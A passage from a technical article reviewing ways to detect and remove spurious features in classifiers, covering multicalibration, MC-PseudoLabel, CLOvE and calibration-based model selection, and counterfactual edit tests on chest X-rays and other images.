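If K(h_e) is at most α for every hospital, then no relabelling of the scores lowers the squared error in any hospital by more than 2√α. Conversely, if no relabelling lowers it by more than α, then K(h_e) is at most √(α/D), where D is the smallest hospital's share of the pool.

These bounds can be tightened. The best relabelling in hospital e lowers the squared error by the average of δ(p)², where δ(p) is the gap between the score p and the rate of illness among patients in e with that score. K(h_e) averages m(p)δ(p)² over the same patients, where m(p) is how many times more common the score is in e than in the pool. Since m(p) is at most 1/D, the second bound can be α/D, which is much smaller when α is small. In the Background section's table, every gap is 0.05 and both scores are equally common in the two hospitals, so K(h_e)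 and the possible improvement are both 0.0025. The first bound allows an improvement of 0.1.

### The largest family, and what it costs

If the weights depend only on features, E[Y | X] always passes, so enlarging the family never makes the task impossible. But weights that depend on the label can make it impossible. For example, the weight h(x, y) = y counts only ill patients, so a calibrated model can pass only by predicting every diagnosis perfectly.

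Wu and colleagues work out the largest family of weight functions that a calibrated model f can satisfy. The family consists of all weighted sums of the density ratios of populations in which f is calibrated. Equivalently, a weight function h belongs to the family exactly when h and Y are uncorrelated among patients with the same score. For a yes-or-no label, this means that ill and healthy patients with the same score have the same average weight. The model that uses only the lungs meets this condition because the average weight is 1 for both groups. The model that also uses the mark doesn't, because at its highest score B's weights are 1.21 for ill patients and 0.63 for healthy ones.

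The condition also explains why differences in base rates caused the earlier false alarms. If a hospital differs from the pool only in having more ill patients, its weight is higher for ill patients than for healthy ones at every score.

To describe the trade-off with accuracy, Wu and colleagues choose some features Φ and split the largest family for the predictor E[Y | Φ] into two parts:

- **Accuracy weights** depend only on Φ and the label. A model that passes for all of them is at least as accurate on the pool as E[Y | Φ].
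- **Invariance weights** have the same average for every combination of Φ and the label. A model that passes for all of them is invariant across environments that share the joint distribution of Φ and Y, however the other features vary.

Adding features to Φ enlarges the set of accuracy weights that depend on features alone and shrinks the set of invariance weights. If Φ contains everything, the only invariance weights left are constants, and the model can use all the features. If Φ is empty, only a constant prediction can pass, unless the features determine the label. In the example with marks, choosing the lungs as Φ raises the squared error on the pool from 0.123 to 0.128. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues could avoid such an increase in error because their groups depend only on features.

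### The MC-PseudoLabel algorithm

MC-PseudoLabel, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, turns an ordinary model into a multicalibrated one through a series of regressions:

1. Train a classifier to estimate P(e | x, y), the probability that a case came from environment e. Weighted sums of these probabilities serve as grouping functions.
2. Take an existing model, for example one trained with ERM, and round its scores to a fixed set of values.
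3. Within each level set, fit the labels by linear regression on the grouping functions. The fitted values are called pseudolabels.
4. Retrain the model to predict the pseudolabels from the features alone.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the pseudolabels' advantage, meaning how much lower their squared error is than that of the scores, stops shrinking.

The pseudolabels can use information about the environment that the model lacks. If they still fit the labels no better than the scores do, that information adds nothing once the score is known.

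A small example with a numerical label shows how the spurious feature disappears. Let Y = S + ε and V = Y + η, where S, ε and η are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. S is stable and V is spurious. The grouping function is η = V − Y, which is an invariance weight for Φ = S. Without rounding, the first rounds are as follows.

| Round | Label or pseudolabel | Best prediction from S and V |
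|---|---|---|
| Start | S + ε | 0.50 S + 0.50 V |
| 1 | 1.20 S + 0.60 ε | 0.90 S + 0.30 V |
| 2 | 1.18 S + 0.29 ε | 1.03 S + 0.15 V |
| 3 | 1.11 S + 0.14 ε | 1.04 S + 0.07 V |
| 4 | 1.06 S + 0.07 ε | 1.03 S + 0.03 V |

V helps predict Y only because it contains information about ε. Each round reduces the share of ε in the pseudolabel, so V becomes less useful and the prediction approaches S.

Wu and colleagues prove that this works for Gaussian data in general. The distance to E[Y | Φ] is eventually multiplied by M each round, where M is the fraction of the variance unexplained by the stable features that the spurious features can explain. In the example, M is 1/2. If M were 0.9, reducing the distance tenfold would take about 22 rounds, so the algorithm is slowest where the spurious correlation is strongest. The proof also starts from grouping functions that are invariance weights for Φ,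 and choosing them requires knowing which features are stable.

For other data, there is no proof of convergence, but the pseudolabels' final advantage can certify the result. If it is at most α/B, then K(h) is at most α for every grouping function h whose square never exceeds B. Stopping alone doesn't guarantee this, because the algorithm also stops if the advantage gets stuck at a high value.

That happens in the example with marks. Suppose the algorithm starts with the best pooled model, which gives each of the four kinds of patient its own score. Patients within a level set then differ only in their diagnosis, so the hospital weights take one value for the ill and another for the healthy. Linear regression on these weights reproduces the diagnoses exactly, so the pseudolabels equal the labels and retraining returns the same model. The advantage stays at 0.123 even though a multicalibrated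 model exists. Wu and colleagues designed and tested the algorithm for numerical labels, with good results on real data, and left classification to future work.

As with any calibration check, a model can also pass this certificate by memorizing the labels used to compute it, or by always predicting the average label if that average is the same in every environment.

### Is one source enough?

Wu and colleagues describe their theorem as stronger than that of Wald and colleagues because multicalibration on a single source distribution is enough for invariance. But with environment labels, that single source is the pooled data from all the hospitals, and computing the weights P(e | x, y)/P(e) requires a classifier trained on the hospitals' names. The theorem restates the comparison between hospitals as a condition on the pool, but it doesn't reduce the number of hospitals needed.

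Without environment labels, an assumption has to replace them. One design by Wu and colleagues uses the weight (f₀(x) − y)², where f₀ is a reference model, on the assumption that a hidden minority group is where that model makes its largest errors. They tested it on predicting a ship's power consumption. This weight would be a poor choice for diagnosis. Suppose the reference model gives a score of 0.9 to a group of patients, 90% of whom are ill. Each ill patient then has a weight of 0.01 and each healthy one 0.81, so ill patients make up only 10% of the group's total weight, and a perfectly calibrated model would fail the test.

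The theory usefully extends Lemma 1 because it applies to any set of populations whose density ratios someone can write down, including populations nobody has sampled. As in the two-bit example, passing for A and B also covers every population whose density ratio is a weighted sum of theirs, but not a hospital where cloudy lungs are a weaker sign of illness.

The earlier cases of false assurance remain. In the chest-tube example, every patient has a weight of 1 for either ward, so the model that only detects the tube still passes.

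If watermarks identify the hospital, P(e | x, y) no longer depends on the diagnosis. The weights then depend only on the features, so E[Y | X] is multicalibrated for these weights even if it relies on the watermark and the mark.

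## Training and selecting models by calibration

Calibration can test a finished classifier, but Wald and colleagues also use it to make models more accurate in new environments. They propose three methods: choosing among trained models, adjusting the scores of one model, and retraining part of a network with a penalty on calibration error. Their 2021 experiments showed large gains in accuracy, but such gains do not by themselves mean that a model has stopped using spurious features.

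### Choosing among trained models

Given several trained models and k training environments, the selection rule picks the model f with the lowest average ECE,

(1/k) Σₑ ECEₑ(f), subject to: validation accuracy of f ≥ a chosen threshold.

The threshold excludes uninformative models, such as those that predict a constant. Wald and colleagues recalibrate every candidate before comparing them, because a model's scores can be wrong even when patients who share a score have the same outcome rate in every hospital. By Lemma 1, replacing the scores of such a model is enough to calibrate it in every hospital.

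They tested the rule on Colored MNIST, in which the digits are red or green and the label is again whether the digit is below 5. Colour is correlated with the label during training, and this correlation is reversed in the test environment. They trained 100 models with each of ERM, IRMv1 and CLOvE. Across these models, accuracy in the test environment had a correlation of −0.92 with the average ECE on held-out images from the training environments, and −0.59 with the IRMv1 penalty on the same images.

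In the selection experiment, a quarter of the labels were flipped, which again limits a classifier based on shape alone to 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label in 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The model with the best validation accuracy scored 85.4% in the training environments and 11.0% in the test environment, so it relied almost entirely on colour. The model selected by ECE scored 65.0% in the test environment.

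The ECE can detect reliance on colour here because a model that uses only colour is 85% confident on average but right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, which gives an ECE of 0.05 in each.

However, selecting models by ECE worked only with an accuracy threshold below 75%. Above that, test accuracy dropped sharply towards that of the colour-based model. The researchers knew where to put the threshold because they had flipped the labels themselves, but someone choosing an X-ray model does not know how accurate a model that uses only the lungs could be.

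Liu (2022) ran an independent test for a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating the Performance of the Model Selection with Average ECE*. Liu generated three synthetic datasets much like those in Theorem 1. The first had four spurious features and seven training environments, the second had five and seven, and the third had seven and ten. On each dataset, Liu trained 400 small neural networks that differed only in their random starting point.

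The correlation between average ECE and accuracy in new environments was −0.84, −0.64 and −0.70 on the three datasets. Validation accuracy was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.37, 0.37 and 0.31. These results support the selection rule, but the conditions were favourable because all three datasets have at least d + 2 environments, which is almost always enough for linear classifiers. The thesis does not report how accurate the selected model would have been.

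A larger test on real images found a much smaller effect. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to checkpoints, the copies of a network saved at intervals during training. The researchers trained 540 networks with five methods on three image benchmarks and saved 51 checkpoints of each. Among the checkpoints within 0.5 percentage points of the best validation accuracy, they chose the one with the most reliable probabilities, measured by log loss and by a calibration error averaged over classes.

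The rule was designed on one benchmark. On the 360 networks from the other two, it slightly improved calibration in the new environment. Accuracy there rose by 0.21 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50, so it may not have changed. Across all 540 networks, the rule lowered accuracy for 118, including 76 that lost at least one point.

This does not contradict the Colored MNIST result. Checkpoints of one network with nearly the same accuracy probably use much the same features, so choosing between them makes little difference. In Colored MNIST, the stable classifier was about ten points less accurate in training than the colour-based one, so a tolerance of 0.5 points would have excluded it.

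Liu, Li and colleagues also show why an accuracy threshold is essential. Without one, the untrained network had the lowest ECE on the OfficeHome benchmark in 94.4% of runs, and the selected models averaged 2.55% accuracy in the new environment. An untrained network is close to a constant predictor because it gives nearly the same probabilities to every image.

They also prove that no rule based only on the training environments can always find the most accurate checkpoint in a new environment. If two checkpoints disagree about an image, a new environment could consist of that image alone, and its label could match either checkpoint's prediction.

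### Adjusting the scores

Isotonic regression is a standard way to recalibrate a model. It replaces the score f(x) with z(f(x)), where z is the non-decreasing function with the lowest squared error on validation data. Wald and colleagues call it naive calibration when the data are pooled from all environments. Their alternative, robust calibration, minimizes the error in the worst environment:

z* = the non-decreasing z with the lowest value of maxₑ (1/Nₑ) Σᵢ (z(f(xᵢ)) − yᵢ)²,

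where Nₑ is the number of validation cases from environment e.

Robust calibration is meant to limit the worst calibration error across environments, but it can increase it. In the Background section's table, 15% of patients with a score of 0.1 and 85% of those with a score of 0.9 are ill in hospital A, compared with 5% and 95% in hospital B. Naive calibration leaves the scores unchanged, with an ECE of 0.05 in each hospital. Robust calibration changes them to 0.15 and 0.85, which lowers the ECE in A to 0 but raises it in B to 0.10.

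This happens because squared error also includes uncertainty about the diagnosis, which no relabelling can remove. Even with the correct scores for each hospital, the error is 0.1275 in A and 0.0475 in B. A therefore remains the hospital with the higher error, and the method fits A alone. Subtracting each hospital's lowest achievable error before taking the maximum would avoid this and leave the scores at 0.1 and 0.9 here.

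Neither kind of recalibration can reverse the order of two patients' scores, though it may make them equal. A recalibrated model predicts illness if z(f(x)) is above 0.5. Since z never decreases, this is the same as f(x) being above some cut-off. Recalibration can therefore change the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions only by moving the cut-off on the old score.

Recalibration also can't normally remove a feature's influence from a score. Suppose a linear score f(x) gives non-zero weight to the size of a mark, which can be any number. Changing only the mark's size can then move the score to any value, so the recalibrated score z(f(x)) depends on the mark unless z is constant.

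The exception is a model with so few scores that z can merge exactly the right ones. In the earlier example of cloudy lungs and marks, the best model on the pooled data gives these scores:

| Patient | Original score | After robust calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, marked | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Cloudy, unmarked | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Clear, marked | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Clear, unmarked | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The mark no longer affects the score. This works because the lungs count for more than the mark, so every patient with cloudy lungs has a higher score than every patient with clear lungs. Even in this case, the yes-or-no predictions do not change.

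Liu's thesis also tested naive calibration on 200 synthetic datasets, each with four training environments and four new ones. Accuracy in the new environments rose by 3.2 percentage points for logistic regression, 2.1 for a linear support vector machine, 1.5 for a neural network and 0.5 for AdaBoost. The changes for decision trees, random forests and naive Bayes were not statistically significant.

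For logistic regression, the AUC also rose, by 0.038. A strictly increasing z would leave the AUC unchanged because it preserves the ranking, so the rise must come from tied scores or from a change in the classifier itself. Liu used the software tool CalibratedClassifierCV, which by default refits the classifier on several parts of the data and averages the results, so the experiment may have tested more than recalibration.

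### The CLOvE penalty

To change which features a model uses, one generally has to retrain at least part of it. CLOvE (Calibration Loss Over Environments) does this by minimizing

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(f) + λ · MMCEₑ(f) ],

where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e and λ sets the weight of the penalty. MMCE, the maximum mean calibration error, comes from a 2018 paper by Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain. For m cases from one environment, Wald and colleagues use the form

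MMCE = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢ − rᵢ)(cⱼ − rⱼ) · k(rᵢ, rⱼ).

Here rᵢ = max(f(xᵢ), 1 − f(xᵢ)) is the model's confidence in its predicted label, and cᵢ is 1 if that label is correct and 0 otherwise. The function k, called a kernel, gives more weight to pairs of cases with similar confidence. Wald and colleagues use k(r, r′) = exp(−2.5(r − r′)²).

If a model is right less often than its confidence implies, c − r is negative on average, so the products tend to be positive and the penalty rises. Unlike the ECE, the penalty needs no bins and changes smoothly with the confidence, so ordinary training methods can reduce it.

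Wald and colleagues state that CLOvE is zero only if the classifier is calibrated in every environment. With unlimited data, however, a zero penalty guarantees only that a model with confidence r is right in a fraction r of cases. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 both mean a confidence of 0.9, so errors at these two scores can cancel. Suppose that equally many patients get each score:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
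|---|---|---|
| Ill among patients with a score of 0.9 | 95% | 85% |
| Ill among patients with a score of 0.1 | 15% | 5% |
| Correct predictions at a confidence of 0.9 | 90% | 90% |

The penalty is zero in both hospitals, although every score is too low in A and too high in B. In general, if m(p) is the number of patients with score p and q(p) is the fraction of them who are ill, the penalty is zero when

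m(r) · [q(r) − r] = m(1 − r) · [q(1 − r) − (1 − r)]

for every confidence r above 0.5.

This is the same as full calibration if r and 1 − r never both occur as scores. It is also the same if the two scores mirror each other, with equally many patients at each and q(1 − r) = 1 − q(r). The errors at the two scores then have opposite signs, so the equation holds only if both are zero. The two-bit classifiers that Wald and colleagues analyse have this symmetry because reversing both features changes their scores from p to 1 − p. For these classifiers, CLOvE does exclude the incorrect solution that IRMv1 allows.

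The symmetry no longer holds when base rates differ. The earlier model used only stable signs of disease and failed a calibration test in a hospital where 10% of patients were ill. Suppose it gives 90% of ill patients a score of 0.9, 90% of healthy patients a score of 0.1, and the remaining patients in each group the other score. Its predictions are then right 90% of the time in that hospital too, so CLOvE is zero. The penalty therefore doesn't wrongly flag the model, but it also accepts scores that a doctor can't use.

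*Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) defines a more general kernel error that covers all of a model's probabilities, and derives MMCE as the special case that uses only the top one. For a yes-or-no label, if we replaced c − r with y − f(x) and had the kernel compare scores instead of confidences, the penalty would be zero exactly when the model is fully calibrated.

With more classes, errors can cancel in more ways. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) distinguishes "confidence-ECE", based on the top prediction, from class-wise ECE, which measures each class separately. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) found that, within one bin of a network's confidence scores, the error was about 0.15 for one predicted class and 0.045 for another, a difference that averaging over the bin hides.

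The wide kernel also weakens the penalty, because errors at different confidences partly cancel. If half the cases have a confidence of 0.6 and half 0.9, errors of 0.1 in opposite directions produce only about a ninth of the penalty that errors in the same direction would. Small batches weaken the penalty further by adding noise. With 64 cases from one environment, a perfectly calibrated model with a confidence of 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.09/64, or about 0.0014, while being wrong by 0.05 everywhere adds only about 0.0025.

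Wald and colleagues tested CLOvE on a version of Colored MNIST where IRMv1 fails. Colour was the stable feature, disagreeing with the label in 5% of images in every environment, and shape was the spurious one. Most CLOvE models came close to the best stable classifier in the test environment, while the IRMv1 model with the lowest training objective came close to the unwanted solution from the two-bit analysis. In the original setting, where both penalties can in principle work, both methods found nearly stable models, but IRMv1 found more of them.

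Training for invariance can improve calibration. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) reports that a stronger IRMv1 penalty improved calibration in the new environment of Colored MNIST.

### The WILDS results

Wald and colleagues also used WILDS, a benchmark of real datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in realistic ways. In Camelyon17, models detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital. In FMoW, they classify satellite images into 62 kinds of land use, and the table reports accuracy for the region where it is lowest. In CivilComments, they identify abusive comments, and the environments are the demographic groups mentioned in the comments. The table gives the accuracy of ERM models before and after each method, averaged over four random seeds.

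| Dataset | Original | Naive calibration | Robust calibration | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

CLOvE gained 11.5, 9.1 and 16.7 points. On CivilComments, naive calibration alone gained 13.3 points, about 80% of CLOvE's gain. Because the label is yes or no, those 13.3 points came from a better cut-off on the same score. A better cut-off also explains half the gain on Camelyon17. This reasoning does not apply directly to FMoW, because adjusting the scores of its 62 classes separately can change which class scores highest.

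A better cut-off can be valuable, as the edema example in the Background section showed.

CLOvE's remaining gains could come from dropping spurious features, but they could also come from new data or new layers. Wald and colleagues took the finished model's internal features and trained only a new classifier with three hidden layers on them, using validation data that the original model had never trained on. None of the reported comparisons includes the same new classifier with λ = 0, which would separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the new data and layers.

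Such retraining can help a lot even without a calibration penalty. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) trained new last layers on the features of a fixed network for Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photos with water or land backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.0% with ordinary training and 81.2% with training on equal amounts of data from each combination. The validation data for Camelyon17 were also balanced, with 15,000 images from each of four hospitals.

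Wald and colleagues also changed the standard data splits because their methods need validation data from several environments. The standard Camelyon17 split uses three hospitals for training and a fourth for validation, but they used all four for both. Their results are therefore not comparable with other published scores. For FMoW, the validation data included images from 2013–2016, which are closer to the test years (2016–2018) than the training images from 2002–2013 are. This may explain part of the gain on FMoW.

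Four seeds is also a small sample for Camelyon17. The accuracy of the original ERM models had a standard deviation of 14.4 points across seeds, so the average of 66.7% has a standard error of about 7 points. CLOvE reduced the standard deviation to 4.9 points, which may matter as much in practice as the higher average.

CLOvE's advantage over simpler recalibration also depended on the starting model. When Wald and colleagues started from IRM models on CivilComments, naive calibration raised accuracy from 40.6% to 69.0%, while CLOvE raised it to 68.5%.

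The fourth WILDS dataset, PovertyMap, has a numerical label, the wealth of a place seen in a satellite image, so CLOvE was not applied to it. In new countries, robust calibration raised the correlation between the ERM model's predictions and the true values only from 0.832 to 0.834. It raised the IRM model's correlation from 0.735 to 0.815, but naive calibration raised it almost as much, to 0.812.

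### CLOvE against other methods

Wu and colleagues later compared CLOvE with their own algorithm, MC-PseudoLabel. Their two datasets with several environments both have numerical labels, so their version of the CLOvE penalty must differ from the original. On ACSIncome, models predict the incomes of people in the United States, and the environments are groups of occupations. On PovertyMap, the score is the lower of two correlations between predicted and true wealth, one for rural areas and one for urban areas.

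Wu and colleagues tried 20 settings for each method and chose the best in several ways. The table compares two of these ways. One uses average performance on validation data from the training environments, and the other uses performance on target-environment data, which are normally unavailable.

| Method | ACSIncome error, chosen on training environments | ACSIncome error, chosen on target | PovertyMap correlation, chosen on training environments | PovertyMap correlation, chosen on target |
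|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.487 | 0.452 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| IRM | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| GroupDRO | 0.481 | 0.433 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| CLOvE | 0.455 | 0.450 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MC-PseudoLabel | 0.428 | 0.411 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

On PovertyMap, CLOvE tied for the best result when Wu and colleagues used target data to choose its settings, but it fell below ERM without those data. Its score fell further, to 0.42, when they chose settings by performance on the worst training environment instead of the average. They attribute this to the setting λ, whose best value depends on how the target differs from the training environments. But the uncertainties are 0.06 to 0.09 for most of these scores and 0.13 for the score of 0.42, so neither CLOvE's lead nor its fall is certain.

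On ACSIncome, CLOvE clearly beat ERM when the models were tuned without target data, but the two were almost equal when target data were used for tuning. Most of CLOvE's advantage therefore came from being easier to tune with only the training environments. All the methods did much worse than an ERM model trained on target data, which had an error of 0.332 on ACSIncome and a correlation of 0.71 on PovertyMap.

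MC-PseudoLabel has no λ to tune, and it had the best score on both datasets when Wu and colleagues chose settings without target data. In the test on a ship's power consumption, which used no environment labels, its error was 1.61, against 1.92 for ERM and 1.69 for the next best methods, with uncertainties of about 0.2 and settings chosen the same way. MC-PseudoLabel settings that gave lower error on familiar data also tended to give lower error on the target data, which was not true of ERM, so ordinary validation would be more useful for choosing among MC-PseudoLabel models.

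### Better calibration from the same model

Temperature scaling can improve a model's calibration in new environments without changing the classes it predicts, so the improvement can't be due to the model dropping spurious features. The method divides a network's raw class scores by a positive number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A higher T makes the model less confident but doesn't change which class is most likely.

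In 2022, Yu, Bates and colleagues, in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, extended this to several environments:

1. Find the best temperature for each training environment separately.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts this temperature from the network's internal features.
3. For each new input, predict a temperature from its features and apply it.

They tested the method on distorted photos (ImageNet-C), microscope images of cells (RxRx1) and photos of landmarks (GLDv2). The table gives the average ECE of the top prediction in new environments for one type of network, ResNet-50.

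| Dataset | Unadjusted | One temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 6.9% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| RxRx1 | 26.2% | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| GLDv2 | 11.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% |

Accuracy is identical in all three columns. In some new environments, a single temperature worked slightly better. Still, the probabilities became more useful. On RxRx1, estimating the network's accuracy in a new environment from its average confidence gave a mean error of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for a single temperature.

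The method works by using information about the environment. On ImageNet-C, the predicted temperatures closely matched those that Yu and colleagues had fitted to each environment separately, although the method is not given the environment's name for new images. The earlier model similarly used a hospital's watermark to adjust its scores. A model can therefore become better calibrated across environments by making more use of features that identify the environment.

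Octadion and colleagues found a similar separation between a model's training and the reliability of its outputs, but they use "calibration" in a different sense. In conformal prediction, a model returns a set of labels, and calibration means choosing the threshold for including a label. The aim is for the set to contain the true label at a stated rate, here 90%. The model's probabilities do not need to match observed frequencies.

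With one threshold for all images, an ordinarily trained model's prediction sets contained the correct label for 89% of Waterbirds test images, but only 51% of waterbirds on land. That group made up 2.5% of the calibration data, so it had little influence on the threshold. Using a separate threshold for each combination of bird and background raised coverage of the worst group to 85% without retraining the model, but the average set for that group grew from 1.08 to 1.28 labels.

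Training method affected the worst group's coverage much less once each group had its own threshold. Across two datasets and four pretrained networks, that coverage differed between methods by up to 36 percentage points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate ones. When Octadion and colleagues retrained a whole network in three ways on Waterbirds, the difference was 25 points with a shared threshold and 0.4 points with separate ones.

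They also removed the spurious attribute (background on Waterbirds, gender on CelebA) from the features of two of the networks. After they removed 20 directions that predict the attribute, a linear classifier could predict it only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of at most 0.64. Coverage of the worst group with separate thresholds changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. Near-target coverage in every group therefore doesn't show whether the model's features contain the spurious attribute.

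## Testing reliance by changing the feature

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a technician's mark is to add or remove the mark, leave the rest of the image alone, and see whether the score changes. This measures functional reliance, which calibration does not. The test doesn't require hospital names or diagnoses, but someone has to suspect the mark first and be able to make that edit cleanly.

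### How an edit test works

1. Name the feature and collect images from outside the training set.
2. For each image x, make a copy x′ that differs only in that feature.
3. Run the model on both and record the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| and the share of cases in which the predicted label changes.
4. Repeat with an edit that should make no difference, such as removing the mark and putting it back, to see how much the editing itself disturbs the model.

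*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) measures, during training, the share of image pairs in which the network predicts different labels for the two images. When that share gets too high, the method prioritizes making the network treat the two images alike. It needs pairs for only about 3% of the training data, but it requires knowing the spurious feature in advance.

The share of labels that change can miss a classifier's reliance on a feature. In the example of cloudy lungs and marks, the best pooled model gives patients with cloudy lungs a score of 0.91 if they have a mark and 0.77 if they don't. Removing every mark would lower the marked patients' scores by 0.14 without changing any diagnosis, so the scores are worth recording too.

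Sample size matters here too. If no label changes in 300 pairs, we can be 95% confident that the label would change for fewer than 1% of similar images.

A mark in the corner of an image is easy to edit. Removing a chest tube is harder, because the editor has to redraw the lung behind it and may make the lung look healthier. *RoentMod* (2025) points out that radiologists never reviewed the output of several earlier X-ray editors.

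Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, check their image editor in three ways. An edit that sets a feature to the value it already has should return the same image. An edit followed by its reverse should return the original. Separate classifiers should detect a change in the intended feature but not in others, such as the patient's apparent age and sex.

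Changing the feature sometimes unexpectedly leaves the classifier's output the same. An image editor described in *PRISM* (2025) removed medical devices from chest X-rays, but a classifier trained to detect devices still reported them. According to *PRISM*, the classifier had probably learned to infer devices from fluid around the lungs, which often accompanies them. Traces of the devices left by the editor could produce the same result.

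### Flipping the view of an X-ray

Technicians usually X-ray patients from behind if they can stand, and from the front if they are too ill to stand. Patients with a lot of fluid around the lungs (an effusion) are less mobile, so a model could use the view as a shortcut for detecting effusions.

Xing and colleagues trained ten classifiers, artificially strengthening the link between view and effusion in the training data from one classifier to the next. They then edited test images to show the other view. This edit changed 11% of effusion predictions for the classifier trained with no artificial link and 47% for the one trained with the strongest link. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, so it gave little indication of how much they relied on view.

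The 11% could come from real reliance, from scores close to the cut-off or from side effects of the edit. According to a separate classifier, only 73% of images kept their effusion status when the view changed. That classifier also makes mistakes, with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.86, so it is unclear how many of the other 27% were real side effects. But a faulty editor would affect all ten classifiers, so it can't easily explain why the rate quadrupled.

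Xing and colleagues also added view-flipped images to the training data. Under the strongest link, this lowered the share of predictions that changed from 59.3% to 11.5%. They used the same kind of edit for training and testing, so the classifier may partly have learned to ignore the editor's version of a view.

### Searching for features that nobody has named

An edit test can't find a shortcut that nobody suspects. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, a method that searches for features automatically. It uses an image generator with thousands of internal controls, each of which mainly changes one aspect of a picture, such as glasses, eyebrows or lighting. Detect adjusts the controls the classifier is most sensitive to, one at a time, and keeps those that lower the classifier's raw score by more than 40%. A vision-language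 model then compares the pictures before and after each change and labels the change as relevant or irrelevant to the task.

The researchers tried this on two classifiers that detect whether a person is wearing glasses, with accuracies of 99.7% and 99.2%. Of the controls that influenced the first classifier, 65% related to glasses, compared with 41% for the second, which the researchers had chosen because it was reputed to be robust. The first classifier's output also changed with eyebrow height and clothing, and the second's with face width and lighting.

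Detect tests functional reliance, but only on features its generator can vary. Its controls don't separate features perfectly, so an edit to the eyebrows may slightly alter the glasses. In medicine, an expert would have to replace the vision-language model, which Chen and colleagues don't consider reliable there. A feature that is irrelevant to the task may still have the same link to the label in every environment.

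Another approach is to change an image as little as possible until the model's prediction changes, and then ask a person whether the correct label has changed too. Suppose a model detects smiles in photos that carry a watermark. If the edit makes the watermark bolder but does not change the mouth, the model relies on the watermark. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds such images to the training data with their original labels.

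Delzer and Bender (2026) compared CFKD with four other correction methods in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They made most of the tests deliberately hard, with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the smile data, 98% of smiling faces had a bold watermark and 98% of the other faces had a faint one. That left eight training images and two validation images for each of the two rare combinations.

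The uncorrected smile classifier was 94% accurate on validation data but only 51.3% accurate on test data with the same number of images of each combination. CFKD raised the test accuracy to 79.6%. It had the highest average group accuracy in six of nine tests, but gave no improvement on one version of the tissue images. Bender is one of CFKD's inventors, and a model trained on unbiased data took the place of the human judge, so the method may do less well elsewhere.

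The study also tested SpRAy, which clusters heat maps of the pixels that influence a model's predictions. SpRAy sorted images reliably only in a synthetic dataset, where the spurious feature was the brightness of the background. On tissue images from two hospitals, it picked out black bars covering part of some images rather than the colour difference between the hospitals' images. It found no usable groups when the spurious feature was gender. Delzer and Bender knew which feature they were looking for, and someone who didn't would probably do worse. Even a clear cluster shows only which pixels influence the predictions, so it can justify an edit test but can't replace one.

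Two validation images per unusual combination were too few to choose good settings for the correction methods, and would also be too few for a calibration check. Edit tests have an advantage here because an editor can turn hundreds of common images into rare combinations.

### Comparing a feature's influence across environments

*From Training to Deployment* builds a test for spurious features on its replacement measure, which swaps a feature's value for a random one from a reference environment. Let C(e) be the average change in output for cases from environment e. The normalised sensitivity ratio is

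NSR = variance of C(e) / (mean of C(e))²,

taken over all environments except the reference. A ratio of zero is meant to identify a causal feature, and a positive ratio a spurious one. The method needs at least three environments and assumes that only spurious features have a different distribution in each.

In a linear model, C(e) is the absolute value of the feature's weight times the average distance between the feature's values in e and in the reference environment. The weight cancels in the ratio. The paper presents this as a strength, because the test can catch a spurious feature even if its weight is small. But it also means that the ratio does not measure how much the model relies on the feature, which C(e) does.

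The ratio also doesn't depend on the labels, so it can give the wrong answers in the running examples. In the example with marks, both hospitals have half their patients ill and half marked. Replacing the mark at random changes it half the time, and each change moves the pooled model's score by 0.14, so C(e) is 0.07. C(e) is the same in any other hospital that marks half its patients, even if the marks go mostly to healthy people. The ratio is then zero, and the test classifies the mark as causal.

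The test gives the opposite result for smoking. If 20% of patients smoke in the reference hospital and 60% and 40% smoke in two others, C(e) is 0.56 and 0.44 times the weight. The ratio is therefore positive, and smoking counts as spurious. The paper acknowledges this second limitation.

In simulations that met its assumptions, with at least five environments and large enough shifts, the ratio separated the two kinds of feature perfectly. The evidence from real data is weak. For bicycle rentals, the researchers counted 8 of 12 features as causal. The best versions of the method ranked the features, and on average 75% of their top seven were among those 8. The figure for LASSO, a standard method, was 58%, but a random choice would average 67%. On wine data, the best versions reached 57%, and a random choice would average 55%.

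### Finding the affected images

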